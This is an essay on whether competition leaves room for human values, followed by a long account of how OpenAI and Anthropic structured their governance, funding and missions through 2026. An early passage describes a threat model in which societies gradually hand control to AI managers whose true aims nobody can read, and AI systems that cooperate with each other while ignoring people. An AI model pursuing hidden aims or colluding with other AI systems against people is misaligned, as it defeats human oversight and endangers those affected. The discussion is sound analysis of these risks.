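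Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run but thought the early years were dangerous. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a faction in one cares more about efficiency and makes its side more productive. The other side copies it to keep up, and the factions gradually take over both. Christiano asked why the faction would be more productive if the other side could invest just as much. Critch answered that simple aims such as higher output are easier to agree on than complicated ones such as protecting human life, so the parts of each society that pursue output would cooperate well. Christiano doubted this, arguing that American and Chinese manufacturers that shared their secrets freely would lose to rivals that sold them.

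Shulman added that a few governments and companies control most of the world's AI and could slow down while still staying ahead of everyone else. He said honest AI advisers would warn their leaders if they were heading for extinction. Critch was less confident. He saw a 10% or greater chance this century that competing cultures would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out.

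Christiano seems to have the better argument about firms that grow at slightly different rates. If human checks cut a firm's growth from 30% a year to 29%, after ten years it would still be 93% as large as a rival that kept growing at 30%. Critch's worry is more serious in markets where the fastest firm wins everything. If one trading firm responds to a price in a thousandth of a second and another waits an hour for a manager's approval, the slower firm loses the whole trade. Critch's story also relies on AI managers whose true aims nobody can read, so it is partly about misaligned AI, as Christiano said.

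### Where slack comes from

Competition has never removed all slack, partly because of institutions, the most basic of which is secure property. The fund that spends 3% a year can run hospices with its $724 million even though its rival is 18 times richer, as long as the rival can't take the money. Bostrom doubted that this protection would last, because powerful competitors might steal from slower ones or persuade governments to change the law in their favour.

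Market power also creates slack. A firm with few rivals can earn more than it needs to survive, and its owners can spend the difference on a cause. AT&T's telephone monopoly helped pay for the research at Bell Labs that produced the transistor. Patents on Novo Nordisk's drugs have funded its foundation's grants. But customers partly fund this slack by paying higher prices, and it disappears when a patent expires or a better product arrives.

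Taxes can protect slack more deliberately. If both funds in the example paid 1% of their assets into a common pot each year and split it equally, the fund that spends 3% would end up with a stable share of about 14% of their combined assets, instead of falling towards zero. Bostrom suggested taxing the most ruthlessly efficient ways of organising minds and subsidising those that leave room for a worthwhile life. People might not fund such subsidies voluntarily, even if they all wanted such lives to continue, because each could leave the cost to others.

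A country that supported unprofitable activity while its rivals did not would grow more slowly than they would. Bostrom therefore argued that only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest authority, could sustain such support permanently. That may be true over millions of years, but Christiano's arithmetic suggests that a country giving up a little growth would fall behind so slowly that it could maintain generous policies for centuries.

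Assadi lists three things that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements between countries, and weapons that favour defence so heavily that a slower society can ignore its rivals. Early farmers had none of these. They were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread across the world, although most people would probably not have chosen it. If each safeguard has an even chance of failing, even when the others have failed, the chance that all three fail is one in eight.

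Modern countries tolerate costly choices. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. But he warns that rapid technological change may be hiding the effects of competition, because the winning practices keep changing before they can spread everywhere. If technology stopped advancing, those practices would have more time to spread.

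Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require limits on competition from agents that only want to grow, but he is frightened that enforcing those limits might bring dangers such as totalitarian rule and an end to experiment. One person who commented on his talk guessed that doing nothing about such agents would reduce the future's value by about 20%. If the loss were that small, it would be a poor reason to accept a world dictatorship. But the commenter also thought such agents would require serious countermeasures if attack proved easier than defence in space.

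### AI systems that are not for sale

Some people propose building AI systems that are good to people for their own sake and letting them compete with commercial ones. An obedient AI system at a tax software company might help the company lobby to keep tax returns complicated. A system that cared about people in general would refuse, so a non-profit would probably have to build it. Its developers could use the same techniques as commercial companies, and the system could be useful without taking over the world.

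The non-profit would still have to pay for computing power, which puts it in the same position as the fund with a mission. Suppose it and a commercial rival each earn $10 million a year after running costs. If the rival's owners take out $4 million and the non-profit spends $4 million helping people who can't pay, both have $6 million left to invest. The non-profit could then keep up, but not if investors gave the rival $1 billion to buy better chips. It would also turn down profitable work it considered harmful, which the rival could take. Donated computing power would help, as would customers who preferred an adviser with nothing to sell.

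Some good behaviour might survive even without any slack, because it helps those who practise it to compete. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human values evolved under harsh competition, so competition need not destroy everything we care about. But people learned to cooperate mostly with others who could help or hurt them, and were much less kind to the animals they farmed. AI systems could likewise cooperate very well with each other while having no need to cooperate with people.

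### Growth, costs and secure property

The dispute depends first on whether groups that spend on people can earn the same returns as groups that don't. If they can, and the cost is a limited sum that grows more slowly than their wealth, their share of total wealth may settle at a high level. If the cost is instead a constant percentage of their wealth, their share keeps falling, though slowly when the percentage is small. If human supervision makes them too slow to win any business, they may fail before the size of the cost matters.

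How long growth lasts matters just as much. The fund that spends 3% gets richer even as its share falls, but only because the total is growing. Once the total stops growing, as Hanson expects it eventually must, a smaller share means a smaller amount. So a charity might do well for centuries and still disappear in the end. Bostrom would care a great deal about that, though it would matter very little to the charity's patients today.

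Security of property matters most to patient savers. If a fund has a 1% chance each year of losing everything to war, theft or a hostile government, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 2% a year, the chance falls to 13%. Nobody can confiscate care that a hospice has already given, so the case for spending on the mission now grows stronger as property becomes less secure.

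## AI companies bound to a mission

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared that profit-seeking companies would develop powerful AI carelessly. Both organizations soon needed more money than donors would give, so they raised it from investors who expected a return. Their record is the best evidence so far on whether a company that depends on investors can keep to its mission.

### From donations to capped profits

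OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced $1 billion in pledges, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to take investors' money. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and a reported $10 billion more from 2023.

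In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss doubts that such caps restrain investors much. Big technology companies often invest for other reasons, such as early access to new products. Microsoft, for example, could also gain by renting computing power to OpenAI and adding OpenAI's models to Office.

Weiss adds that a cap can make investors impatient. Suppose the investor with the $1 billion cap can either sell her stake now for $900 million or wait two years while the company makes its product safer, after which the stake has an even chance of being worth $2.4 billion or nothing. Waiting is worth $1.2 billion on average without the cap but only $500 million with it, so she sells. But the cap would equally deter her from a reckless gamble with the same odds, so it could either improve or reduce safety.

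### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, the non-profit's directors used their power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do so, but Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

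A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether directors could stop a dangerous product, but much better evidence for what Weiss calls informal control. Whoever supplies a company's money, computing power or knowledge can pressure its directors, even directors who care only about the public, because the company may fail if they resist.

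OpenAI's staff sided with the manager over the board, which also fits poorly with Hwang and Lund's theory that staff will hold a non-profit's managers to its purpose. The staff may have believed that he served the mission better than the board did, but they also had a lot of money at stake.

### Who controls OpenAI now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its non-profit a shareholder without control of the business. Investors were pressing for change, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, could halve a promised investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. In April 2025 a public letter, whose signers included three Nobel laureates, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

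OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. Its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, its business became a public benefit corporation, and it removed the caps on profit.

| Owner | Stake in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | about 26% |
| Microsoft | about 27% |
| Employees and other investors | about 47% |

The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them, so like Novo Nordisk's foundation it has control with a minority of the shares. It also received a right to more shares, which pays off if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, but set conditions:

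- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

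The first condition is unusually strict, because an ordinary public benefit corporation only has to balance its purpose against profit. Its effect depends on who applies it, and at the time of the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out listing that year, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of public concern about safety (Garfinkle, 2026). He may have meant it, but OpenAI has also had trouble raising money. It wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected, so it lowered its targets to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026).

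### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024. He argued that his donations and his messages with Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had created a charitable trust, and that the two men had breached it and enriched themselves. He wanted up to $150 billion for a charitable trust and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure.

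The jury rejected Elon Musk's claims on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. The nine jurors unanimously found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. The verdict form covered only timing (The Decoder, 2026), so the court never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had broken it.

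Musk announced he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said the decision set a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because the date the deadline passed is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Appeals in that court often take more than a year.

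Deadlines for filing a lawsuit are a particular problem for enforcing a mission, because missions tend to change gradually. OpenAI took investors' money in 2019, took far more in 2023, and removed the profit caps in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may be unable to show harm, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the change is obvious. The attorneys general had an easier task in 2025, since they could examine the restructuring before it happened and negotiate its terms.

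### A rich foundation with one main asset

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it as the American charity with the most assets. It held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, or $167 billion in all, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. The comparison is slightly unfair because the restructuring set the size of the foundation's stake only in late October. In 2024 the non-profit gave $7.6 million, according to OpenAI's tax form.

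An advisory board had urged OpenAI to give the non-profit significantly more resources (Fortune, 2026), and the Foundation later made much larger promises. At the restructuring, it committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. In March 2026 it announced that it would spend $1 billion that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

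A billion dollars is 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. A private foundation with the same assets would generally have to pay out about 5% a year, or more than $8 billion. But public charities have no such minimum, and the legal scholar Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the Foundation still counts as one. If it became a private foundation, it could also have to give up some of its control over OpenAI, because private foundations generally may not hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares.

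The Foundation could not spend most of the $167 billion right away, because OpenAI pays no dividends and, until it goes public, the Foundation would have to find private buyers for its shares. To raise $8 billion a year at the end-of-2025 price, it would have to sell about 6% of its original holding each year, which would reduce its stake from 26% of the company to about 11% after ten years. It could sell fewer shares if the price rose, but selling many at once could push the price down.

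The Foundation's wealth also ties it to the company it is supposed to supervise. If its safety committee held back a model and OpenAI's shares fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. The directors could not keep that money themselves, but they might still be swayed by sincere concern for the patients it could have helped. Selling shares and investing elsewhere would reduce this conflict. Other non-profits have also questioned the Foundation's independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

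### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and set up a public benefit corporation. They later gave power over its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. Under the original design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust would elect one of the company's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. The trustees would also get advance notice of some major decisions.

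Large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, according to the charter rules described in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The trustees were also slow to use their power to elect a majority of the board. They had this power from November 2024, but by the middle of 2025 they had filled only two of their three seats.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and changed its structure to prepare for the sale. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust still elects a majority of directors. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Like the Trust's share, the founders' share carries no right to profits.

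Public shareholders have at most 49.9% of those votes, however many shares they buy. The founders' votes follow the public vote if most of the founders can't agree, and lapse after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Trust's votes do not expire.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust protects the mission much better against outside investors than against Anthropic's own people.

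| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The Foundation elects all of them | The Trust elects a majority, and the founders' share decides the rest |
| That body's financial stake | About 26% of the company in October 2025 | None |
| Check on that body | Attorneys general, who can enforce their conditions | Founders and employees acting together |
| Shares meant for charity | The Foundation's own stake | About 5%, in a Public Benefit Fund |

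The Trust's financial independence gives it an advantage over the Foundation, because a trustee who votes for caution doesn't make the Trust poorer. Expertise is a bigger worry. Lichtenberg lists an empty seat and four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Weiss makes the more general point that outsiders may be less biased than a company's managers but also know less about its products.

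Shareholders also have a small power, because Delaware's rules for listed public benefit corporations let anyone who owns at least $2 million of Anthropic stock sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose. At the November 20 price of $88.91, that is about 22,500 shares.

The need for capital gives other companies influence that the voting rules don't show. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). But *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the company had committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

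Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders and lenders. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers Anthropic finance to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. Google bought $10 billion of shares and had agreed to provide up to $10 billion more on certain conditions. Google's shares carry no votes, but a trustee would find it harder to ignore a threat to withhold computing power.

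### Refusing the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can cut a company off from defence work. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

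Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). But the government had made a parallel designation under a different law, and in September a federal appeals court upheld that one, two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

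Anthropic clearly accepted a risk for the sake of a principle. The contract was worth only about 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026, but the designation could have driven away other customers with defence contracts. The refusal also won Anthropic admirers, and the Claude app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so the company's principles and commercial interests were not entirely opposed. Because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the Pentagon's terms himself, the dispute is better evidence about the founders' values than about whether the Trust could impose those values on less willing managers.

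Competition has had more effect on Anthropic's promises about its own research. In 2023 it said it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause alone, arguing that this would achieve little while rivals carried on. The traders who cancelled vaccine donations had the same excuse, but Anthropic's is weaker because it has so few rivals. Mowshowitz finds the same attitude in Anthropic's listing documents. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does. In the documents, it also describes using AI to build better AI as essential to keeping up with rivals.

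### Staff who resigned

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly. He warned that AI could cause human extinction. Garfinkle reports that alarm followed and that Amodei responded within days. According to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

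David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

These two people knew more about the companies than outsiders do and gave up well-paid jobs, so their warnings deserve weight. But thousands of colleagues stayed, and employees who are satisfied with a company's safety work have little reason to say so publicly. Neither company's structure gave the objectors a better option than leaving. In a charity, committed workers can help keep managers to the mission. If the most worried people leave an AI company, that check weakens when they think the company needs it most.

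### The lawyers' doubts

Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements that move control or profits away from founders and investors to protect the public. For governments to encourage them, the arrangements would have to change what companies do without stopping useful companies from raising money and hiring good people. Weiss thinks the best-known versions have trouble meeting either condition.

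On this view, legal form matters least. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company can put safety first if they can plausibly argue that doing so will be profitable in the long run, and an ordinary charter can give safety-minded shareholders a veto. A special form can also be easy to abandon. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation and dropped that status in 2024 without announcing it.

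*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned article in the Harvard Law Review, is also sceptical. Its title borrows a phrase from Hart and Zingales, who described how a company with scruples can lose them in a takeover. Suppose a bidder plans to drop a costly safety rule and can therefore offer $110 for shares worth $100. A shareholder with a thousandth of the shares knows her choice will hardly affect the outcome, so she sells, even if she would have voted to keep the rule. The Harvard article argues that special structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's may not stop this drift, because the companies still depend on people with strong reasons to want profit. Anthropic's new share classes almost completely block a hostile takeover, but the company still depends on those people.

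Weiss goes further and sees no reliable basis for assuming that an "aligned" startup serves the public better than any other. That seems too strong. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, two attorneys general had authority over its restructuring, and the non-profit kept the power to appoint directors. An ordinary company could have made a similar change without asking the attorneys general.

The warning about cost also applies poorly to the two leading companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public purpose could lead some investors to discount its shares, but on November 20 the shares closed 7% above the offer price. Weiss accepts that unusual structures can work for a few elite startups, and is more worried about ordinary ones that have to compete for investors' attention.

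### Could donations have paid for it?

OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind. The figures support the claim that it needed investors. Garfinkle reports that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, well over a thousand times what it received in donations. The $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its share sale is about a fifth of what Americans give to charity in a year.

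However, a company that needs investors doesn't necessarily have to give them control. Anthropic's new shareholders paid $83 a share even though their votes will almost never decide anything. The argument from cost therefore justifies selling shares and perhaps removing the caps on profit, but not OpenAI's original plan to end the non-profit's control.

It also assumes that a non-profit has to build the most powerful models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has been a non-profit since Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014. It publishes its Olmo language models with their training data and code, so researchers can trace a model's answer back to the text it learned from. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the training data and code for their leading models secret. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million in money and equipment for open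 models. That is a large grant for a research institute, but Anthropic's share sale raised about 770 times as much.

Ai2 has no investors who could push it to release a model early. But its models are much smaller than the leading ones, so it has little influence over how fast the industry moves. It also has trouble keeping staff, since it can't offer them shares in a company worth a trillion dollars. In March 2026 its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down, and he and several senior researchers went to work for Microsoft.
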